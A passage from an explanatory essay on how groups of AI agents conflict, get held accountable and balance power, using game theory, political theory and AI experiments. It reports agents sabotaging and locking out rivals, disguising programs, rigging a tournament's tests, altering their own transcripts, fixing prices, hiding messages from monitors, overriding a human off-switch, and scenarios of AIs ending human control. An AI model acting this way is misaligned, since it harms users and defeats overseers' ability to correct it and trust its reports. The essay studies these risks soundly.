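The other version arises when one side is about to become stronger. Suppose A and B share a server whose use is worth 1 per day, and both value each day at 90% of the one before. If they fight, the winner keeps the server permanently, and fighting reduces B's payoff by 1. B has a 50% chance of winning today but only a 20% chance from tomorrow, when A gains new access rights.

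If B fights today, it expects 5 − 1 = 4. If it waits, the most A can offer is the whole server for today. From tomorrow A can take nine tenths of it, because B will then prefer the remaining tenth to a fight it would probably lose. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B:

1 + 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1.9

B attacks now because it expects a bad settlement once A is stronger, even if A does not intend to attack. A would promise to be generous, but it would have no reason to keep the promise then.

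States face these problems because no authority above them can enforce their agreements. Agents working for one company have such an authority. The finance director can hold the payer and the approver to a compromise, provided the director knows about it. The problem is more serious for agents with different owners. Enabling them to make binding promises could help them keep the peace but also make their threats more credible.

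Fearon considers a third cause of war, a dispute over something the sides can't divide, but finds it less convincing. The sides can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars.

### Three copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic created a dispute of this kind after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It started three copies of one model and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a machine that all three could control, and only one version could end up in use. The copies didn't know about each other at first. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic studied 120 runs for each model.

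Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents undid each other's work, stopped each other's programs and locked each other out of the machine. Some disguised their programs to keep rivals from removing them. The three copies shared a model and its dispositions, but they still fought once their instructions were incompatible.

Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked out the others, and some ended through passivity, when all but one agent refused to continue. Others ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, and the rest never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

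That 98% describes only how the fights ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before the agents reversed the outcome and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models aren't always more cooperative and can use force more quickly.

Fearon's model explains the fighting between the agents fairly well. Attacking first had a large advantage because an agent that locked out its rivals first could win almost everything. The agents also lacked information about each other. Each knew only its own instructions, so a colleague's ordinary work looked like sabotage.

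The truces are harder to explain, since any agent could have broken one. The agents may have held back because they could ask a human to settle the dispute, which warring states can't do. They may also have cared about more than their tasks. A Mythos Preview agent that considered locking out the others worried about harming "real colleagues", and an Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had behaved badly while its peers had acted with integrity. Such concerns give an agent more to lose by fighting, which widens the range of deals it would accept.

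All three agents were copies, which may also have helped, since copies might understand each other's motives more easily. A truce between agents from rival developers would be a harder test.

False suspicion can divide agents even when they share a goal. In the AI Village, agents built a game together while each secretly rolled a virtual die every day. An agent that rolled a one had to hide an egg reference in the code. One agent noticed irregular spacing in GPT-5's code and decided it was a secret message about eggs. Kozobarich found that the spacing contained no such message, but the group voted GPT-5 out.

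The group also voted out an agent that had a technical fault. An administrator explained the fault the next day, but the others let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the agent had falsely claimed technical problems. The AI Village isn't a controlled experiment, and the rules of this game encouraged suspicion. But any team that looks for wrongdoers can accuse the wrong member, and a payments team that removed an honest approver this way would lose one of its safeguards.

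### Who was harmed, and who was restrained?

The agents fought over the program on test machines. In a real company, the users who gave the instructions would be among the first to suffer, because none of them would have a working program until the fight ended, and their customers might lose the service too. One agent raised the concern that an endless contest would make the live system unusable.

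Suppose the sales department tells one agent on a payments team to keep supplier records in one format, and the legal department tells another agent to use a different one. Each agent keeps converting the files back to its own format, and the payer can't read the bank details. The suppliers go unpaid even though neither agent is trying to harm them. The experiment supports this argument against disunity, that outsiders can be harmed by a conflict they have no part in.

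It gives less support to the idea that conflict is a useful check. The agents were willing and able to stop each other, as the case for division requires. But each objected to tasks that differed from its own, and all three tasks were harmless. The conflict blocked legitimate work and gave the agents a reason for sabotage that none would have had alone.

If one agent had received a harmful task, its rivals would probably have obstructed it too, but only while it was in their way. Two agents whose harmful tasks didn't conflict would have had no reason to fight. Rivalry can therefore stop some harmful acts by accident, just as it stopped harmless ones, but a payments team needs an approver that objects to a forged invoice because it is forged.

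Conflict may also restrain the wrong agents. In the runs that ended because agents became passive, those that refused to escalate left the machine to the one that hadn't given up. A company that relied on such contests would tend to give control to its least scrupulous agent.

One possible benefit of conflict is that it is easy to notice. A live program that keeps changing languages will probably attract attention sooner than three agents cooperating quietly. OpenAI took eight days to detect suspicious activity from the united swarm that attacked Hugging Face. But agents in conflict have a reason to hide what they are doing, as some did in this experiment. The experiment also didn't test whether people would notice the fighting sooner.

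A company can prevent some of the harm that comes from its agents having different goals by separating their powers. In the experiment, the agents had different goals but the same power over one machine. If the owner had let only one agent change the live program and required the others to ask first, the agents could still have disagreed, but none could have won by locking out its rivals.

### Truces at the users' expense

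At most one of the three instructions could succeed, so even a good truce had to disappoint at least two of the users. In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. This matters because it let people choose among the incompatible instructions.

In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a tournament to see which version of the program performed best. Much like the lotteries Fearon describes, the tournament let them settle a dispute over something they couldn't divide. But it wasn't a fair draw, and in one run the agent working in the programming language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, warning itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

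The winning program may have been the fastest, but a losing user might have wanted another language because the company's staff knew how to maintain it. That user had not agreed to the tournament or its tests. Fearon notes that human leaders may start wars because soldiers and citizens suffer the consequences, though his own model leaves this out. Similarly, an AI agent may fight too readily or concede too much because its user will bear the losses.

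Hammond and colleagues suggested that conflict might worsen as models become more capable. Mythos 5's truces are some evidence against this. But an agent that is good at ending conflicts may also be good at making deals that harm outsiders. The agents that fixed prices in Anthropic's market games avoided a costly fight at their customers' expense.

One precaution is to let agents negotiate but require each to get its user's consent before abandoning an instruction. Another is to judge each agent by what it achieved for its own user, as Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend for agents that represent different people. By that measure, a tournament that produced one working program and ended the sabotage would still have failed two of the three users.

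## Can a divided collective be corrected and held to account?

The two users who lost such a tournament might want to know who decided to drop their instructions. Each agent could answer that the other two had agreed to the same contest. Alexander Hamilton (1788) made a similar complaint about governments in *The Federalist 70*, which argued for a single US president instead of an executive council. He wrote that a plural executive tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He gave the example of New York, where the governor shared the power to appoint officials with a small council. When people asked who was responsible for a scandalous appointment, the governor blamed the council, which blamed him for proposing the name.

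Hamilton thought dividing executive power deprived the public of two protections. Officials fear disapproval less when they share the blame, and voters struggle to identify who is at fault in time to remove or punish them. He also doubted that sharing power among a few people makes it safer, because the public watches a lone ruler closely, while a small group can combine its members' influence. He thought Rome's decemvirs, ten officials who seized power, were more dangerous together than any one of them would have been alone.

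He objected to several people sharing one power, but he supported the separation of powers, with lawmaking and judging given to other bodies. A payments team in which three agents vote on every payment resembles a plural executive. If instead only the approver can authorise a payment and only the payer can send it, the bank's log shows which agent did what.

Separate roles still leave what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they had caused and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the whole organisation equally.

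Suppose the payments team sends money to a fraudster. An intake agent misread the account number, a matching agent didn't compare it with the supplier's file, the approver trusted the match, and the payer sent the money. Who caused the loss, who should answer for it, and who can prevent another are separate questions that may have different answers. The intake agent may have caused the loss, but it has no money to repay the supplier and no reputation to lose, so the company and its finance director have to answer for it. Suspending the payer may be the quickest way to prevent another loss, even though the payer did nothing wrong.

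### A decision that no member's reasons explain

Even a perfect record of every vote may not explain why a group decided as it did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose three agents must decide whether to pay an invoice, and all agree that the company should pay only if the supplier is verified and the amount is right.

| | Is the supplier verified? | Is the amount right? | Should we pay? |
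|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each agent's own answers are consistent. If the supplier asks why the company refused to pay, nobody can give a reason that the group accepts. Agent B refused because it thought the amount was wrong, but the majority thought it was right. Agent C refused because it doubted the supplier, but the majority considered the supplier verified. Agent A agreed with the majority on both points but wanted to pay.

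If each agent independently answers yes to each of the first two questions 80% of the time, the group will contradict itself in this way on about one invoice in ten.

The team could instead vote only on the two checks and pay whenever both pass. It would pay this invoice, although two of its three members would refuse. If the invoice turned out to be forged, B and C could both truthfully say that they had opposed paying it, yet each had helped pass the check that the other thought should fail. By choosing which questions the team votes on, a coordinator can decide the outcome.

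Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't generally solve the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual views on connected questions like these, give all members equal weight, treat all questions alike and still guarantee complete and consistent group judgments, so a designer has to give up at least one of these properties.

One option is to stop giving the agents equal weight and assign each question to one agent. If C alone judges suppliers and B alone judges amounts, the team refuses the invoice for two clear reasons, and the finance director knows which agent gave each. But if C is wrong about the supplier, no other agent can outvote it.

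### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Most failures don't come with a record of how each agent voted. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 records of failed tasks from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and the step at fault in each. They looked for a "decisive" error, one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest if there were several. Language models given the same task identified the correct agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the correct step in at most 14.2%.

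Later methods do much better. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from a team's final result and traces it back through the handoffs of work between agents. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also examines handoffs, but checks at each one whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. In one of its examples, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. An agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer.

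| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 184 natural failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same 184, with the correct answer to each task supplied | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, using two smaller models | 1,140 longer records, averaging 156 steps, without the correct answers | About 52% | 22–24% |
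| Guo and colleagues | 1,228 failures in five sets, most of them artificial, without the correct answers | 66.8% | 57.6% |

Artificial failures, which researchers create by inserting an error into a record, can make the problem look easier than it is. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 91% of artificial failures but only 27% of natural failures in another collection. A company investigating a lost payment has a natural failure and probably a long record, so it should expect results closer to the lower figure.

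Low scores may also mean that there was no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that helped to cause a failure, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, an expert who thinks an agent should have searched the web first will blame an earlier step than one who thinks writing a program was a reasonable start. Answers sampled repeatedly from a language model often matched the explanations that different experts had given.

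The choice of definition can also change which agent is blamed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the agent that missed the last chance to recover, if catching the error was its job. In the payments team, the intake agent that misread the account number is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' rule, while under Chen and colleagues' rule it would be the matching agent or the approver, depending on whose job it was to catch the mistake. Chen and colleagues' rule already contains a judgement about who should answer for the loss, and a company can apply it only if it has given somebody the job of checking.

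### When no single contribution was necessary

Suppose three agents each tell the payer that a supplier has confirmed its new bank account, and all three are wrong. The payer would have sent the money after hearing from any one of them. Each agent can truthfully say that the payment would have gone out without its message, and a search for a single error whose correction would have stopped the payment may find none.

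Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, proposes a method for such cases called Collective Dependence Analysis. It measures how strongly a set of messages supports an action by how much more likely the deciding model is to choose that action than an alternative. Each message then gets two scores:

necessity = support from all messages − support from all the others without this one

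sufficiency = support from this message alone − support with no messages

The scale is logarithmic and stops at 4, where the action is 16 times as likely as the alternative. Each of the three false confirmations might have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 4. If the payer had needed two different facts before acting, each would have had high necessity and little or no sufficiency. The method then tests combinations of up to eight leading messages to find the smallest group whose removal takes away most of the support.

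Chidichimo tested this on simulated conversations in which messages led a model to break a rule, such as one about backups or payments. The model then repeated the decision with some messages removed. When three messages were interchangeable, removing the strongest one left violations in 99% of reruns, while removing the group the method selected left them in 10%. Across all arrangements, removing the selected messages cut violations from 93% to 6%.

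Interchangeable messages also mattered when agents wrote the messages themselves. In a simulated software launch, agents sometimes switched off audit logging although a rule required it. Of the 485 violations that Chidichimo analysed, 61% depended on messages that could substitute for one another. An investigator who removes a single suspect message will therefore often find that the violation still occurs.

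The method needs access to the deciding model's probabilities or many repeated samples of its decisions, and it became less effective in longer conversations. It also finds support for good decisions as readily as for bad ones, so somebody has to decide first which action was wrong. In a game where players try to vote out impostors, its removals cut correct votes against the original impostor from 92% to 54%.

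A capable model may not need the method in simple cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the full conversations and picked out exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of 2,520 cases. In the agents' own conversations about the software launch, removing the messages Astra chose left violations at 9%, the same as with the method. Astra removed twice as many messages, but the agents then made the right launch decision 89% of the time, against 79% with the method.

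Even when we know which messages supported a payment, we still have to decide how much blame each sender deserves. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) makes a member's blame depend partly on what it believed before it acted. In one example, seven committee members vote on a bill that needs four votes. All of them agree that it should pass, but five vote no, so changing any one vote would not have saved it. But if a member who voted no had thought each of the other six was 60% likely to vote yes, it should have expected a 28% chance that its own vote would be decisive. It might also have been able to persuade others with some effort. Similarly, an agent that sent an unchecked confirmation can't excuse itself by pointing to two other confirmations it knew nothing about.

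Even when blame for a loss is divided carefully, the members' shares may not add up to full responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a theorem about groups of people and AI agents in which only members who contributed to an outcome may bear responsibility for it, and none may bear more than its knowledge of the outcome justifies. Once such a group's autonomy passes a certain threshold, full responsibility cannot be divided among the members in meaningful shares. For example, if three members' knowledge justifies at most 30%, 20% and 20%, no member is responsible for the remaining 30%.

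A company can close this gap by making one person or organisation liable for the whole loss, as employers often are for their employees' mistakes. That party's liability is then no longer limited by what it knew, but the supplier can get its money without waiting for an investigation of ten agents.

### Agents that accept correction in a group that does not

The finance director needs to be able to stop the team during an investigation. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a team might not accept correction even if each of its agents does.

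Their starting point is a game with one agent that is unsure what a human wants. The agent can act, switch itself off or wait for the human to decide. Waiting is useful because the human will usually block a harmful act, but the human sometimes makes mistakes, so a very confident agent does better to act at once. Suppose the agent's estimate of an act's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human's choices are. The agent is willing to wait when

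|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if it expects the act to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. If it expects more, it acts without asking, and if it expects less, it switches itself off.

Agrawal and colleagues add a second agent. They assume that one human oversees both agents, that the agents choose at the same time without communicating, and that everyone receives the same actual payoff. The agents may expect different payoffs, but each knows what the other expects. A group accepts correction if it meets two conditions. First, waiting must be stable for all its members, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its choice alone. Second, no other stable outcome can include an agent that would rather not wait.

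In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent overrides the manager. If both campaigns run, they split a budget, so the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1 first.

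| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is off, either agent prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. But if agent 2 launches, agent 1 does better to launch too. If it waited, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 also prefers to launch if agent 2 waits, so it launches either way, and agent 2 then launches too. The only stable outcome is that both override the manager.

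The problem disappears if the value of two acts together is simply the sum of their separate values. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents, but that even a small departure from simple addition can make the result fail. For example, an agent may expect its act to be worth 0.4, with a bonus of 0.15 if both agents act. If the other agent acts, the first agent's contribution is worth 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so it acts too.

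The result shows that a developer can't test agents one at a time and assume that a team of them will defer to a human. It isn't an argument for unity, because two agents with identical expectations would fail in the same way. Each would act if it expected the other to.

The agents may also fail to wait because they distrust each other. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described, only as an illustration, two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each gets 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. But a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2, so both acting is a stable outcome too.

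These results are mathematical and don't measure how often real agents behave this way. They also assume that agents can override the human, so the finance director doesn't need these calculations if the bank already rejects any transfer without the approver's code. In the advertising example, removing agent 1's ability to override would make both agents wait, because agent 2 prefers to wait when agent 1 does. If only agent 2 lost that ability, agent 1 would still launch.

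### Do separate roles leave better records?

Hamilton assumed that people could watch one executive more easily than several. The same may not be true of AI, because when one agent does a whole job alone, the cause of a failure can be hard to find in its long record. A closely united team might be no easier to follow if its agents share one account and pass work around freely.

The evidence is mixed on whether failures are easier to diagnose in single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single agents out of a test of failure attribution because methods already find nearly all their errors in the collection it uses, but that collection consists of artificial failures. Chen and colleagues studied natural failures, including some from a single-agent programming system that they divided into parts such as planning and tool use. Their main method found the decisive step in 29.6% of that system's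 failures, compared with about 31% in each of two multi-agent systems. Replacing a team with one agent may settle which agent was at fault without making it easier to find out what went wrong.

Good records help more. Chen and colleagues' method found the right step 17% of the time when it had only the agents' outputs, and 30% of the time when it also had a description of the system and the instructions and messages each agent had received. Rerunning the team from a suspicious step, to see whether a change would have prevented the failure, raised the figure to 33%.

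Separate roles can produce some of this information automatically. When an approver has to send the payer a code, the request and reply record who asked for what and who agreed. An agent that reads, approves and pays an invoice by itself leaves no such handoffs for an investigator to check. Guo and colleagues found that mapping which steps depended on which brought only mixed improvements. Checking how agents had used the information they received raised accuracy on the step by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

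The agents shouldn't keep these records themselves, since some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts in July. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the model they ran on, which copied every request and response without any change to the agents. A payments team could store such copies where none of its agents can edit them.

A harmful plan can still go unnoticed if the records of it are separate and nobody puts them together. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for espionage, giving separate agents pieces of the work that looked harmless. Anderson notes that this got past Anthropic's monitoring. When work is divided this way, each agent may know too little about the plan to object. Someone other than these agents has to be able to read all the records together.

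### Who answers for the whole team?

Who that somebody can be depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, prepared a guide to this question for the Australian government, published in August. They make no policy recommendations. For each risk they examine, they identify who is in a position to act, and they distinguish three arrangements:

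- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole alone.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and an organisation may not know whose agents it is dealing with.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify which arrangement they are in, choose controls that suit it, decide whether to deploy the agents at all, and recognise the limits of their own power. The payments team falls under singular governance as long as it deals only with the company's own systems. The company can then keep complete records, limit which agents may delegate work to others, and make the finance director answerable to suppliers for any loss. With one person answerable for the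 whole team, the company can divide the work among many agents without creating the confusion that Hamilton described.

Naming the director achieves little if the director can't keep up. The possible failures Reid and colleagues list include oversight becoming overloaded before humans can intervene, and agents exchanging messages that people can no longer understand. A director who approves 5,000 payments a day by clicking a button is responsible for them on paper but isn't checking them. Limiting how much the team can pay before a person looks at the accounts would make that responsibility more realistic.

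Once the team deals with suppliers' agents, the director can no longer inspect or stop every agent involved. Under federated governance, the companies can agree in advance to keep matching records and on who bears which losses. In an open environment there may be no such agreement, and Reid and colleagues look to shared standards, such as ways to establish an agent's identity. Without such standards, if a payment goes missing between the agents of three companies, the supplier may find nobody who answers for the loss, even if each company has a director who answers for its own agents.

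## Is rivalry between collectives safer than division within one?

When a payment disappears between several companies' agents, the supplier may find that nobody takes responsibility for it. But if one company's payments team begins to falsify due dates, a supplier with several customers can sell to the others instead, which a supplier with only one customer can't do. This protection doesn't require anyone inside the dishonest team to object, so all ten agents on each company's team could be copies that agree about everything.

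Talk of a "balance of power" among AIs often merges two questions: how united each collective is, and how many independent collectives there are. The answers combine in four ways:

| | United inside | Divided inside |
|---|---|---|
| **One collective** | A world dictatorship run by copies of one AI | A world republic whose branches check one another |
| **Several collectives** | Rival companies, each with a team of like-minded copies | Rival companies, each with an approver that can refuse a payment |

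Rival companies with united teams of agents may restrain each other, but no agent inside any of them would refuse a harmful order that suited its own company.

*The Polarity Problem* calls a future shaped by one superintelligence "unipolar" and a future shaped by several "multipolar". In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton can still be divided internally, since it could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

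Several organisations could also amount to one singleton. Bostrom's definition includes a world where all advanced individuals or cultures have come to share the same basic values, even without a central government. If five companies' AIs all came to have the same goals, and nobody else could challenge them, having five separate companies would offer little protection.

### What several collectives can do that one cannot

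Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a world of many states, a badly run state may lose ground to its competitors. Other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, and those who stay can copy what works elsewhere. None of these checks is available under a singleton, because they all depend on there being other states.

The July attack gives some support to this argument. No agent in OpenAI's swarm reported or stopped the attack, but Hugging Face, an independent company, locked the agents out and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own models.

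However, having more collectives means more of them can fail. Suppose each of five collectives has an independent 10% chance of acquiring a seriously harmful goal. The chance that all five do is only 0.001%, compared with 10% for a single collective. But the chance that at least one does is 41%.

Whether five collectives are safer than one depends on whether the sound ones can contain a bad one. Suppliers cheated by one collective can take their business to another, but an engineered virus released by one collective does its harm even if the other four are sound. Attempts to contain a bad collective may also spread the conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) warns that a single AI that expects to gain from a takeover could start an arms race or a confrontation that draws in others.

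The collectives may not be independent, either. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88% of the language-model use that companies build into their own software. Thousands of rival companies could therefore have the same fault at the same time. In the example, if all five collectives ran on one model and that model caused the harmful goal, the chance that all five fail would return to 10%.

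### The constitutional case for many AIs

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on new technologies, defends plurality in its book *Gaming the Future*. The chapter *Welcome New Players* describes two dangers of a single AI that dominates the world. Its values might be wrong, and the expectation of it could start a war. A government that believes a rival will soon have such an AI has a reason to attack first, even if the AI is impossible to build.

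The Foresight Institute would instead bring AIs into the institutions that already let people with different goals cooperate, such as contracts and markets. Strong computer security would prevent an AI from taking what it wanted, so it would have to trade. As long as each AI was small compared with all the others combined, it would gain more by upholding the rules than by breaking them.

The model for rivalry between collectives is the US Constitution, which gives officials only the power their jobs require and sets institutions against one another. The Foresight Institute argues that the Constitution's designers were trying to avoid tyranny rather than build an ideal government, and accepted that government would be slower as a result. Designers of AI institutions could likewise try to prevent any one AI from dominating, without first agreeing on which values it should have.

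The chapter acknowledges that AIs may cooperate with each other in ways that people can't follow. In one study it describes, an AI had unfavorable inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it wrote about clouds on the horizon, and another AI worked out the hidden meaning. AIs might also inspect each other's code and make binding commitments that humans could not match.

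This was one critic's main objection to the book. The critic argued that the US Constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and that AIs that can settle a complicated deal in seconds may have far more. They might check one another and still act towards humans as a single unchecked government. The critic compared our position to that of cats. Cats are good at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care, but people also cooperate to have them neutered, and cats can't prevent this even though vets compete with one another.

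This objection requires only that the AIs write rules for each other and leave people out, not that they conspire against people. Venice, as Montesquieu described it, had the same weakness, because its nobles disagreed among themselves but still governed everyone else.

The Foresight Institute's best answer is that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise. A very capable AI might buy services from people to free its own time for more valuable work. This shows that people could gain from trading, but not that AIs would respect people's property if they could take it, or that people would earn enough to live on. The critic expected the truth to lie between the book's optimism and Yudkowsky's view that the AIs would act as one, but couldn't tell which was closer.

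### How competition could end human control

Rivals may also harm people without cooperating against them. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described how humanity might die out although no single person or AI caused it. The main example is the "production web":

1. Competing technology companies sell AI assistants that help managers run their businesses. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work.
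2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
3. The most automated companies, in fields such as mining, construction and robotic manufacturing, trade more and more with each other. Eventually they can operate without any outside supplier. One of them builds an AI engineer that improves the management software, and the companies replace their remaining workers, with generous payments.
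4. Banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators can no longer follow the transactions. Since consumers receive plenty of cheap goods, nobody can make a good legal case against the companies.
5. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people are certain that the companies are working against their long-term interests, they depend on them too heavily to stop them.
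6. The companies no longer need to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details but reaches the same ending. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and prosper. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence.

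Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the rest keep walking, and anyone can take the lead. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so shutting down one company would only leave more business for its rivals. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving each AI.

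A faster version of the story ends with three AI organisations covering the Earth with factories. They divide the planet into three sectors to avoid conflict, which maintains peace and a balance of power between them, but people still lose everything.

In the post's discussion, a critic asked why AIs that really served their companies' owners would let this happen. Such an AI could warn its board, help the boards negotiate a halt, or invest as hard as its rivals and then spend the proceeds on people. The critic argued that the story therefore works only if the AIs are already misaligned in the ordinary way. Critch answered that the boards would already have told their AIs to consult them less often, because consultation slowed the companies down. Every board would want the others to reverse that instruction, but any board that did so alone would put its company at a disadvantage.

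Much depends on how far human control slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one grows by 10% a year while the other keeps its human checks and grows by 9%. After 50 years, the company with checks still has 39% of their combined business. If the checks reduce its growth to 5%, its share is only 9%. Critch's story is a scenario, so we can't use it to judge which figure is closer to reality. It does show that a world with many competing companies could lose human control even if no company set out to remove it.

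### Why rivals become more united inside

The boards in Critch's story give up an internal check because of competition from outside. Bostrom (2004) described the general problem earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He considered a state or other local power that protects worthwhile activities, such as art and friendship, which makes it somewhat less productive. Rivals that care only about productivity would outperform it, so it would have to abandon the policy or lose its importance. It might even foresee this and abandon the policy early. Competition puts the same pressure on a collective to drop an internal check that slows it down.

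Biologists have a similar explanation for the unity of insect colonies. ASU News' *Study reveals insect 'supersociety'* describes Kern Reeve and Bert Hölldobler's nested tug-of-war model, in which members of a colony compete for its resources while the colony competes with its neighbours. A colony that wastes less effort on internal conflict produces more offspring, so the genes behind its cooperation spread.

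A simple version shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose *m* equal groups, each with *n* members, compete for a fixed amount of food. Each member divides its effort between winning food for the group and taking a larger share of what the group has, and gains in proportion to its effort. Let *r* be the weight it puts on a groupmate's gain compared with its own. The share of effort that goes into infighting then settles at

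A / (A + B), where A = (1 − r)(n − 1) and B = (1 + (n − 1)r)(1 − 1/m)

For groups of ten, this gives:

| Number of groups | Infighting if *r* = 0 | Infighting if *r* = 0.5 | Infighting if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 62% | 17% |
| 5 | 92% | 51% | 11% |
| Very many | 90% | 45% | 9% |

Members of a group with no rivals fight each other intensely because the amount of food is fixed, so they have nothing to gain from working together. The table also shows that adding a single rival produces most of the drop in infighting. Members that care only about themselves (*r* = 0) barely respond to rivals, while those with largely shared interests stop most of their fighting. Copies with exactly the same goal (*r* = 1) don't fight each other at all, with or without rivals. So competition between collectives matters most for those whose members partly disagree, which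 are also the ones where an internal check is most likely to work.

Groups can also come to enforce unity. *The evolution of competition and policing* (Brandvain and Wade, 2007) uses genetic models to show that selection among groups can favour members that suppress competition within their own group, even when doing so harms them. Such policing serves the group and does not protect outsiders.

Experiments with people suggest the same. In a public goods game, the group earns the most if everyone contributes to a common fund, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* found that making groups compete greatly increased contributions, even when the groups changed every round.

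Hamilton made a similar argument about states. He wrote in *The Federalist 8* that if the American states did not unite, the constant danger of war would force them to keep armies and strengthen their executives, because war tends to "increase the executive at the expense of the legislative authority". States that did this would gain an advantage over their neighbours. *The Federalist*, which defends the separation of powers, therefore also warns that rivalry between states would weaken it. This is a problem for anyone who cites the US Constitution as a model for a world of competing AIs.

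The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared European rulers to people running protection rackets. To fight enemies abroad, they had to raise money and soldiers at home, which gave them a reason to crush rivals within their own territory. Historians still dispute how far war made European states, but *War Did Make States* tested one part of the claim and supports the view that war helped states expand. Expansion also reduced the number of competitors. Europe had more than 500 states and state-like organisations around 1500 and has far fewer today, so rivalry between collectives can leave fewer of them.

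War didn't always strengthen rulers against their subjects. Tilly noted that rulers who met strong resistance had to make concessions, including representative institutions. But those rulers needed taxes and soldiers from the people who resisted, and a ruler with loyal AI agents might not.

### Does this happen with AI?

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether rivalry makes AI agents more cooperative. Six agents running on the same small model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one version, each agent played for itself. In another, the agents were split into two rival teams of three and played against both their teammates and the other team. The agents saw neutral labels instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect".

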